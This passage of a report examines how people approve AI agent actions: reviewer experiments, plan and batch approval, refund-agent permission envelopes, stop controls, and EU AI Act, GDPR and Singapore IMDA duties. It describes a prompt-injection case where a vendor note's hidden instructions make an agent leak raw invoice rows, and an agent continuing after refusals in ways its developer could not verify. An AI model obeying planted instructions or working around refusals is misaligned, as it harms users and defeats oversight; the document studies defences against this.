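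Software that translates technical actions into plain words also makes mistakes. Yan tested a language model that sorted tools into categories such as "spend" and "delete" using their names, descriptions and inputs. For 100 tools that were new to the model, its choice of main category matched the human judges' choice 90% of the time. But when Yan simulated rules that forbade whole categories, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked. Requests should therefore show the exact command, recipient or file alongside the plain description, so that reviewers can check the description.

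Plain wording doesn't guarantee a good decision either. In Yan's experiment, the people asked to approve each action individually read clear descriptions and still allowed 40% of the overreach.

### What a refusal means

Many approval requests offer only "approve" and "refuse", and it may be unclear what the agent can do after a refusal. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach was consistent with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend separating the refusal of one action from the refusal of a whole approach. "Don't read my password file" leaves the agent free to look for the password elsewhere, while "don't do anything that needs my password" rules that out too.

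A reviewer may also want to correct a request. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents service lets developers choose between a simple confirmation and "return of control", which allows the person to change the details or add context before the action runs. A reviewer could use this to fix the recipient of an email whose text is already right. The software then has to check that the action it runs is identical to the corrected version the reviewer approved.

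### Harmless steps that add up to a forbidden result

A clear description of the next action may not be enough if the problem lies in earlier steps. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice scenario, an agent asks to send `report.csv` to an auditor. The user had allowed only summary totals, but the agent had copied raw rows into the file because a vendor's note contained hidden instructions.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen that connects the steps. It relies on a recorder that logs what the agent's tools actually did and tracks which files contributed to which. If the agent reads the raw rows and then writes `report.csv`, the recorder treats the file as derived from those rows, even if it can't confirm that the agent copied anything.

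The top of the screen shows the user's restriction word for word. The file's history and the exact action awaiting approval appear below it. Just above the buttons, the reviewer can read that someone built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can also open the log entries behind that statement. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction.

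The 80 volunteers in the experiment each used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The description and the tool's exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
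| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Each group judged 120 bad requests. The group with the least information approved 66, the group with the full log approved 39, and the group that saw the facts arranged around the consequence approved 29. Adding facts therefore accounted for 27 of the 37 fewer bad approvals, and arranging them accounted for the other ten. After adjustment for differences between scenarios and people, the new arrangement reduced bad approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The case for showing reviewers the restriction and the relevant history is therefore stronger than the case for this layout.

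More information also had drawbacks. Reviewers took at least twice as long with the last two screens as with the short description, and they refused more of the harmless requests. In the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with either the log or the new screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence can't convey such a chain and propose a small diagram instead.

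The participants always saw correct statements, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do if the software got the consequence wrong. Hossain and colleagues tested the software separately, on 120 points in scripted tasks where the next action would break the user's restriction. It flagged 107 of them, missed 7, and reported too little evidence for the other 6. Without the records of which files came from which, it recognised 60% of the violations that built up over several steps, down from 86%.

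The software could also block actions with no person involved. Without this blocking, two small language models carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacks. With it, those numbers fell to 6 and 7, and each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. But when parts of the log were missing, the software blocked many actions it couldn't assess, and only 77% of harmless tasks were completed.

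Given these results, software can block an action without asking a person if the records clearly show that it would break the user's restriction. If the records are incomplete, Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the action to a person and stating what is missing. A note such as "The log doesn't show where this file came from" gives the reviewer something specific to find out.

### Approving a plan, an action or a batch

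People could also approve the plan behind a long series of actions instead of judging each one. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single actions, which suggests that they engage more with plans. Plans are in ordinary language, and users see them before the agent has done any work that a change would waste.

It doesn't show that they are better at catching harmful plans. If 1% of plans would lead to serious harm, at least 38 of every 39 rejections must have some other reason. Users might want a different software library or a smaller change. Someone could reject 39% of plans for reasons like these and still approve every harmful one. The people who see plans may also have chosen plan mode because they wanted to discuss the work. To measure how often people catch harmful plans, an organisation would have to add a harmful step to some plans, as it would with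 single actions.

Approving a plan also leaves the execution unchecked. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. But an agent may change its approach when a test fails, or follow instructions it finds along the way. In the invoice case, a plan to "reconcile the invoices and send the auditor the totals" would have been what the user wanted. The agent opened the vendor's note only after starting the work, so reviewing the plan couldn't have revealed the problem.

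An approved plan is safer if software turns it into limits on the agent's actions. The invoice plan could specify one folder to read, one recipient and one type of attachment. The agent could then work without further requests until a step fell outside those limits, such as attaching a file derived from raw rows. It would then request approval, showing the proposed step beside the approved plan.

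Reviewers can also judge a batch of finished work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work, then showing all the changes together, which makes it easier to see how they fit. But reviewers can miss one bad change among forty good ones, so they need to be able to reject changes individually. If an early mistake affects everything after it, the agent may have to start again. Salerno and colleagues cite a study whose 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end.

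Combining these units makes sense for most tasks. The user approves the purpose and limits in a plan, software enforces the limits, and the user reviews reversible changes as a batch. The agent then needs to make separate requests only for irreversible actions and actions that go beyond the plan.

### Making reviewers stop and think

A reviewer can still approve a clear request without thinking about it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose what they call strategic friction, which requires some mental work before an approval. Their suggestions include:

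- having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation;
- letting them choose whether and when to see the agent's output at all;
- asking a question at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?";
- offering several courses of action, so that reviewers have to choose one instead of accepting or refusing a single proposal.

Theirs is a position paper that collects ideas from earlier research. It doesn't test them at approval gates, but experiments with other kinds of AI advice provide some evidence. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which people made decisions about images with an AI's help. Some saw the AI's suggestion only if they asked for it. Others made their own decision first and could then revise it, and a third group had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. Researchers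 call such measures cognitive forcing functions.

These designs reduced overreliance, meaning people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when the AI simply explained itself. But a later study, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), reports that the most effective designs were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

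Ghosh and colleagues' own experiment is closer to plan approval. Their 214 participants did writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews. An AI produced a plan and a draft for each task. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan. Another considered how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

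Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. But participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so an organisation that chose between the two by asking its reviewers would probably have picked the less effective one. Similarly, Yan found that participants felt equally in control under all three designs, although the amount of overreach blocked differed between them.

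These experiments involved images and writing, and their participants weren't interrupting other work to answer an agent. The results justify trying a question about assumptions at an approval gate, but it may not work there. For the setup script, the question might be "Which changes outside the project folder did you expect?" A reviewer can't answer that correctly without looking at the list of changes. A blank box for a reason is easier to fill in without reading the request, because a busy reviewer can type "looks fine" every time.

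Adding friction to approvals is practical only when requests are few. If each request includes a question that takes 20 seconds to answer, the questions add less than five minutes to a day with 14 requests and 50 minutes to a day with 150. With 150 requests, many reviewers would look for a way to turn the questions off.

A compulsory delay is simpler to build, but it doesn't give the reviewer anything to do. In the 2021 experiment, the researchers expected the 30-second wait to help because people could form their own answer in the meantime. A developer who has to wait at an approval gate may switch to another window and click "approve" when she returns. The delay is more likely to help if she can see the instruction and the proposed changes while she waits, but not yet the agent's argument for them.

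Research on security warnings found that changing the layout can slow habituation, but a reviewer who has to search for the recipient each time wastes effort and may miss it. It seems better to keep the facts in fixed positions and change the appearance only for unusual requests. Salerno and colleagues suggest stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse, but reviewers will soon get used to these warnings too if every request carries one.

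### A second reviewer and practice without the agent

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest an additional reviewer for consequential actions. Hossain and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison between adding a reviewer and improving the request. If an action needed approval from two people independently judging the shortest version, each would approve 55% of bad requests, so about 30% would get past both. One person using the consequence-based screen approved 24%. Both arrangements would take about 33 seconds of reviewers' time in total and let through a similar share of harmless requests (84% with two people and 86% with one).

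The assumption that the two reviewers judge independently probably overstates how well the pair would do. If the screen doesn't show where an attachment came from, both are likely to miss the same problem. A second reviewer adds more if she knows something the first doesn't, such as what the data's owner has agreed to share. She should also decide before seeing the first reviewer's answer, so that it doesn't influence hers.

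Mitchell and colleagues advise against choosing a reviewer who benefits from approval. A developer who wants her feature finished today has that incentive when her own agent asks to skip a failing test. But she also knows the task best, so replacing her for every request would lose useful knowledge. An organisation could leave her in charge of ordinary changes and send the few that could harm other people to a colleague who doesn't share her deadline. That colleague needs time for reviewing, and if his manager judged him only on how much work he gets through, he too would have an incentive to approve.

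Good requests and good incentives don't help much if reviewers no longer understand the work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that organisations rotate people between assisted and unassisted work. Someone who still writes database changes by hand is more likely to notice that a deletion command lacks a condition limiting it to one customer. Answering seeded requests gives reviewers practice in spotting bad actions, but not in doing the job itself.

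Its benefits probably come slowly, and it takes up hours of people's time. It is easiest to justify for people who review rare, high-stakes actions, because they may have to take over when the agent fails. General experience may not be enough either. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts rely too much on AI when a task lies slightly outside their field, as when an experienced developer works in an unfamiliar programming language. A database specialist may therefore judge a deletion command well but misjudge the setup script.

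## Documenting an agent's limits and showing that oversight works

When an organisation stops asking people to approve most of an agent's actions, it has to replace the gates it removed with a written envelope. The short envelope for the branch-cleaning agent covered systems, spending, reversibility and stopping. A full one also lists the prohibited actions, the remaining gates, the monitoring, the person who accepts the risk and the date the permission ends. It should still fit on about one page, because an engineer who has to stop the agent at night won't read a long document.

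### What the entries have to settle

The systems entry should begin with the agent's own identity. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends giving each agent a unique identity tied to a person or department accountable for it. If an agent borrows an employee's login, nobody can tell from the log which of them acted, and revoking the agent's access locks the employee out too. The agent also shouldn't have any permission that the person authorising it lacks.

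An agent's authority should be narrow and should expire. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the rules for expense claims and a ceiling for the bank transfer, set at the total of base salaries plus a margin. Hardware checks every action against the credential, then blocks and logs anything outside it. Because a credential can't be reused the next month, someone has to reconsider the limits before each run.

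Actions that nobody anticipated also need a rule. IMDA recommends refusing by default when an agent attempts something that no approval policy covers, or when the reviewer can't be reached. A list of prohibited actions is still useful with that default, because whoever edits the envelope later can see which limits to leave alone.

A stop control must work even if the agent is misbehaving. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) recommends building the control outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with it. It also describes IBM's "containment ladder", which starts by slowing the agent's tool calls, then isolates sensitive resources, and ends with a permanent shutdown. Staff will use a mild control sooner than a drastic one, so the envelope should offer both. Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already done, so the envelope should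 also name whoever has to reverse it.

Somebody should then try to break each limit before the agent starts work. IMDA gives this advice for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent whose default settings are permissive. Trying to send a refund to the wrong account, for example, takes a minute and is the only way to know that the software blocks such refunds.

### A one-page envelope for a refund agent

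Suppose an online clothes shop uses an agent to settle refund claims. On an ordinary day, it handles 100 claims below $100, averaging $40, and 10 larger ones, averaging $200. The shop pays out about $6,000 in total.

| Entry | Limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Refunds on orders from the online shop, using a named model, prompt and set of tools | Changing any of them disables the credential until the risk owner signs again |
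| Systems | Reads orders, delivery records and customers' messages; creates refunds | The agent's own credential, which opens nothing else |
| Actions without a request | Refunds up to $100 on orders less than 60 days old, to the original payment method and never above the price paid | The refund tool |
| Spending and volume | $8,000 and 150 refunds a day, including those a person approves | The payment system |
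| Prohibited | Refunds above $500, payments to another card or account, changes to orders, and refusing a claim | The tool lacks these functions; customer service takes over the claim |
| Remaining gate | Refunds above $100 and up to $500; at most 14 requests a day, including three seeded tests a week; required catch rate 80% | The gate holds extra requests until the next day, and silence never counts as approval |
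| Monitoring | At 9 each morning, the duty manager compares the previous day's total with the usual one and checks 20 random automatic refunds | An alert goes to the risk owner if the manager records no check by 10 |
| Rollback | The money leaves at noon the next day; until then, anyone on the refunds team can cancel | The payment queue |
| Stopping | Anyone in customer service can pause the agent; the engineer on call can revoke its credential; only the refunds manager can restart it | Controls that the agent can't reach |
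| Risk owner | The head of customer operations accepts up to $16,000 from one fault, and $2,400 a month from wrong automatic refunds | Signature and date |
| Expiry | 90 days after the signature | The credential stops working |

The $16,000 is the daily limit of $8,000 multiplied by the two missed checks the risk owner has agreed to bear. If the duty manager finds a fault at the first morning check, the team can cancel the refunds before any money leaves. Each check that misses the fault adds at most $8,000 to the loss. A fault large enough to reach the limit is unlikely to be missed twice. Even if only 10 of the day's 100 automatic refunds were wrong, a sample of 20 would include at least one wrong refund about 90% of the time.

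The daily limit covers approved refunds as well as automatic ones, so the calculation holds even if the reviewer approves every request without reading it. The $2,400 figure comes from assuming that 2% of the month's roughly $120,000 in automatic refunds is wrong.

The agent can't refuse a claim because the customer would bear the cost of a wrong refusal. The shop's morning check is for money wrongly paid, so it would never find a customer who gave up after being wrongly refused.

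### Who answers for the agent

Zheng and colleagues tie the permitted level of autonomy to how much accountability an organisation is willing to accept. An agent shouldn't work at a level where nobody is prepared to answer for its failures, however capable it is. Each of their five levels has a different kind of failure.

| Level | What people do | What the organisation answers for |
|---|---|---|
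| A1 | Carry out the task, calling the agent for single steps | An error in one step, which the person who called the agent can correct |
| A2 | Ask for advice and act on it themselves | A decision that bad advice made worse |
| A3 | Supervise a workflow | An unwanted action, which supervision and reversal can still limit |
| A4 | Set goals and constraints beforehand | A flaw in the design or the constraints |
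| A5 | Set policy | A failure of governance |

If the risk is unacceptable at the highest level that the agent's abilities allow, the organisation moves down a level and reassesses the risk. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the application needs a new design.

A3 permits actions without approval if someone can reverse them or the organisation has another way to limit the harm. The refund agent fits this level because its payments wait until noon the next day. If the shop paid immediately to please its customers, it could not recover most wrong refunds, and the agent would be closer to A4. Changing the payment queue can therefore change what the head of customer operations is accepting.

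Unread approvals at A3 have a similar effect, because they leave the organisation responsible for the kind of failure that occurs at A4, even though nobody agreed to that risk or designed for it.

Zheng and colleagues apply the method to two systems at ExxonMobil. One finds gaps in drilling sensor data and can launch jobs to fill them. It could work at A4, but the company keeps it at A3 and has a supervisor approve consequential repairs, because a bad job could corrupt data that other systems use. The other answers questions about some 20,000 field reports a year. It could work at A3 but only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is in a well.

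These cases show how a company can reason about the level. They don't show that supervision at A3 works, because Zheng and colleagues report no error rates and don't say how often the supervisor refuses a repair. The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's examples, also uses five levels but relies less on supervision. Before enabling the higher levels, it is building software that enforces policy while agents run.

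### Widening, narrowing and suspending the permission

The organisation should decide in advance what would change the agent's autonomy, because once the agent is saving money, its managers will find reasons to excuse a bad result. For the refund agent, the conditions might be these:

| Change | Condition | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the automatic limit from $100 to $150 | Over 90 days, no more than 24 of 1,800 sampled automatic refunds were wrong; a separate check of refunds between $100 and $150 found similarly few mistakes; every limit held | The risk owner, by signing a new envelope |
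| Lower the automatic limit to $50 | More than 12 of a month's 600 sampled refunds were wrong | The refunds manager, the same day |
| Close the gate and have customer service issue refunds above $100 by hand | Reviewers catch fewer than 80% of the latest 39 seeded tests, or requests exceed 14 a day on five days in a month | The refunds manager, the same day |
| Delete the allow rules and restore the requests | A rule goes beyond the envelope, or more than 10% of refunds above $100 run under allow rules | The refunds manager, the same day |
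| Suspend the agent | A refund gets past a limit, the log has a gap, the duty manager misses two checks in a row, someone suspects an outsider is directing the agent, the risk owner leaves without a successor, or the envelope expires | Software where possible; otherwise anyone in customer service |

The table makes it easier to narrow the permission than to widen it. Widening it by mistake may cost the shop money for weeks before anyone notices, while a mistaken narrowing takes some staff time. With 24 mistakes among 1,800 refunds, the true error rate is probably below 2%, the rate the risk owner accepted.

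Bengio and colleagues support relaxing approvals as an agent demonstrates reliability. The evidence has to be how past refunds turned out, not whether people approved them, and those refunds have to be of the kind that the organisation wants the agent to issue without approval. A good record on $40 refunds is weak evidence about $150 ones, where a dishonest customer has more to gain.

Growth in allow rules needs its own condition, because a reviewer who clicks "don't ask again" for damaged goods widens the agent's autonomy without the risk owner's signature. IMDA recommends authority that lasts for a set time or session, but its case studies differ on this. In CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, approval to edit files ends with the session, while approval of a shell command is permanent for that project or command. Tencent has software that asks again if a later command looks suspicious, but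 a permanent approval still needs a review date.

Suspending the agent must also be practical. The shop would then have to handle 110 claims a day by hand, which takes five and a half hours at three minutes each. If nobody is free to do that, staff will hesitate to press the pause button. The envelope's owner should arrange cover beforehand and have staff practise settling claims without the agent.

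### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has the most detailed binding rules on human oversight, but they cover only systems that it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. AI in products such as medical devices and lifts can also qualify, under Annex I. Annex III doesn't list customer refunds, so the shop's agent probably falls outside these rules. An agent that sifts job applications for the shop would probably be covered.

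Article 14 applies mainly to providers, who develop a system or have it developed. They must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

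These duties don't apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These dates don't depend on when technical standards are ready. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the delay didn't change the duties themselves.

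A system already in use before the date that applies to it comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An agent may get a new model every few months, and a provider would be unwise to assume that none of those changes will count as significant.

Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, quotes the European Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", so adding an approval gate would not take a system out of that category. Under the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends heavily on the provider's intended purpose for the system. For example, a system intended to rank job applicants still has that purpose when a person approves each ranking.

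The Act has narrow exceptions, for example for a system that performs only a preparatory or procedural task. A provider can point to the kind of human involvement to help show that an exception applies. Software that extracts details from CVs may qualify, but software that scores the candidates doesn't. A provider also can't avoid the rules by dividing the work among several agents. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the draft, linked agents are assessed as one system if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose.

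A company that only buys AI tools can also take on the provider's much heavier duties if it gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk purpose. Data Protection Report advises technical controls to prevent employees from doing this by accident. An envelope that names the agent's purpose and limits its tools would work here too.

The Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026. It isn't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

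### When a person's involvement counts under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An approval gate matters because a decision with real human involvement isn't solely automated.

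The Court of Justice ruled on a related question in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated a score for how likely a person was to repay a loan, and a bank then decided whether to lend. The agency argued that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender drew strongly on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract, even though the lender made the formal decision.

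The ruling concerned two separate companies, and it set no approval rate above which a person's involvement stops counting. Guidelines that European data protection regulators revised in 2018 address more directly a reviewer inside one organisation. They require oversight to be meaningful rather than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the automated result without really influencing it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

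The refund agent passes doubtful claims to customer service. Suppose it attaches a note recommending refusal, and an employee follows every note without opening the claim. Refusing money that a customer is owed by law may well have a legal effect, and the employee's click wouldn't count as human involvement. For her review to count, she would need to see the order, the delivery record and the customer's account of what happened, and be free to approve the refund.

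Article 22 allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must also let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. An organisation that counts unread approvals as human involvement may never have checked whether an exception applies or set up a way to contest the result, so the gap between nominal and effective autonomy can be a breach of the law. The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so organisations should check the text in force.

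### Singapore's guidance and the doubts about approving every action

IMDA's framework creates no legal duties, but it gives more practical advice about approval gates than either EU law. The latest version, 1.5, dates from 20 May 2026 and was updated on 5 June. It recommends approval checkpoints for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour such as opening a database outside the agent's work, and anything the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

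IMDA also calls for regular audits of whether the oversight works. An organisation should track how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions, how quickly they respond, and which reviewers' decisions differ sharply from the others'. IMDA treats a low rejection rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, but that rate can't be used to tell careful reviewers from careless ones, so the audit should also include the share of seeded test cases that reviewers catch.

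One of IMDA's cases shows how a company can divide up its requests. Dayos, which sells business automation, put an agent on its internal IT help desk. It first scored each type of ticket by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, need no engineer, though a reviewer audits some of them biweekly. Another 30% wait for an engineer's approval. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

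The third question is a useful addition to the usual ones about harm and reversibility. But Dayos classes password resets as fully reversible, when only the password change can be undone. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the impostor may have read confidential files long before the audit. The case study doesn't report how many mistakes the audits found.

In their report on managing the risks of agents, Bengio and colleagues write that as agents carry out longer chains of actions, people can no longer approve each one. They want people to make decisions at defined points, chosen by risk and reversibility, alongside live monitoring, review in batches and help from other AI systems. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including employees of the main AI developers, contributed to the wider consensus.

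Bengio and colleagues cite companies' responses to a US consultation on the security of AI agents as evidence that approving every action is already under strain. The consultation was run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, the government's standards institute. Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, and Anthropic both identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

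All three companies sell agents, and agents that ask less often are easier to sell. Microsoft also pointed to its own product for automating approvals. The companies' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from disinterested experts. The experiments on reviewers support their point about fatigue but don't show that their alternatives are safe.

Bengio and colleagues also cite Anthropic's measurements of how people use agents. Experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when something looks wrong, which could be a reasonable way to supervise an agent whose mistakes they can reverse. But it doesn't help with a payment that has already gone through, and interrupting more often doesn't mean that users interrupt at the right moments.

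### Which duties an unread gate would fail

| Provision | Force | Effect of approving requests unread |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding on providers of high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider may fail if its design makes careful review unrealistic, even though the reviewer can technically refuse |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Binding on deployers of high-risk systems from the same dates | The deployer probably fails if reviewers lack the training, authority or time to judge requests |
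| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding now, for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people | The approval doesn't count as human involvement, so the decision needs one of the exceptions and its safeguards |
| Commission's draft guidelines | Not binding | None: a gate doesn't change the classification, whether or not anyone reads the requests |
| IMDA's framework | Advice | The organisation fails to follow it, because the framework asks for approvals that remain effective and for audits to check them |
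| Singapore Consensus | Advice | The organisation fails to follow it, because a click without judgement isn't a structured human decision |

The entries for Articles 14 and 26 are the least certain, because the duties don't apply yet and no court has interpreted them. A deployer whose reviewers click through requests without reading them could still argue that it had complied with Article 26 if it had trained them well and given them plenty of time. That argument would be much harder to make if its log showed that a reviewer received 150 requests a day and had time to read only 14.

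Many agents fall outside all the binding provisions in the table. For example, a coding agent that deletes the wrong branches makes no decision about a person and serves no high-risk purpose. Contracts, security standards or industry rules may still require someone to approve its work, and an organisation should check these before it removes an approval step.

An approval log alone won't satisfy an auditor who wants to know whether oversight works. The organisation should also keep each signed version of the envelope, the results of attempts to break its limits, the seeded tests, the rechecks of past approvals, and a record of every change to the agent's permissions. The record of permission changes is especially persuasive because it shows whether anyone acted on a bad result. If a company measures a catch rate of 14% and leaves the agent's permissions unchanged, its records will show that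 it knew the gate was failing.
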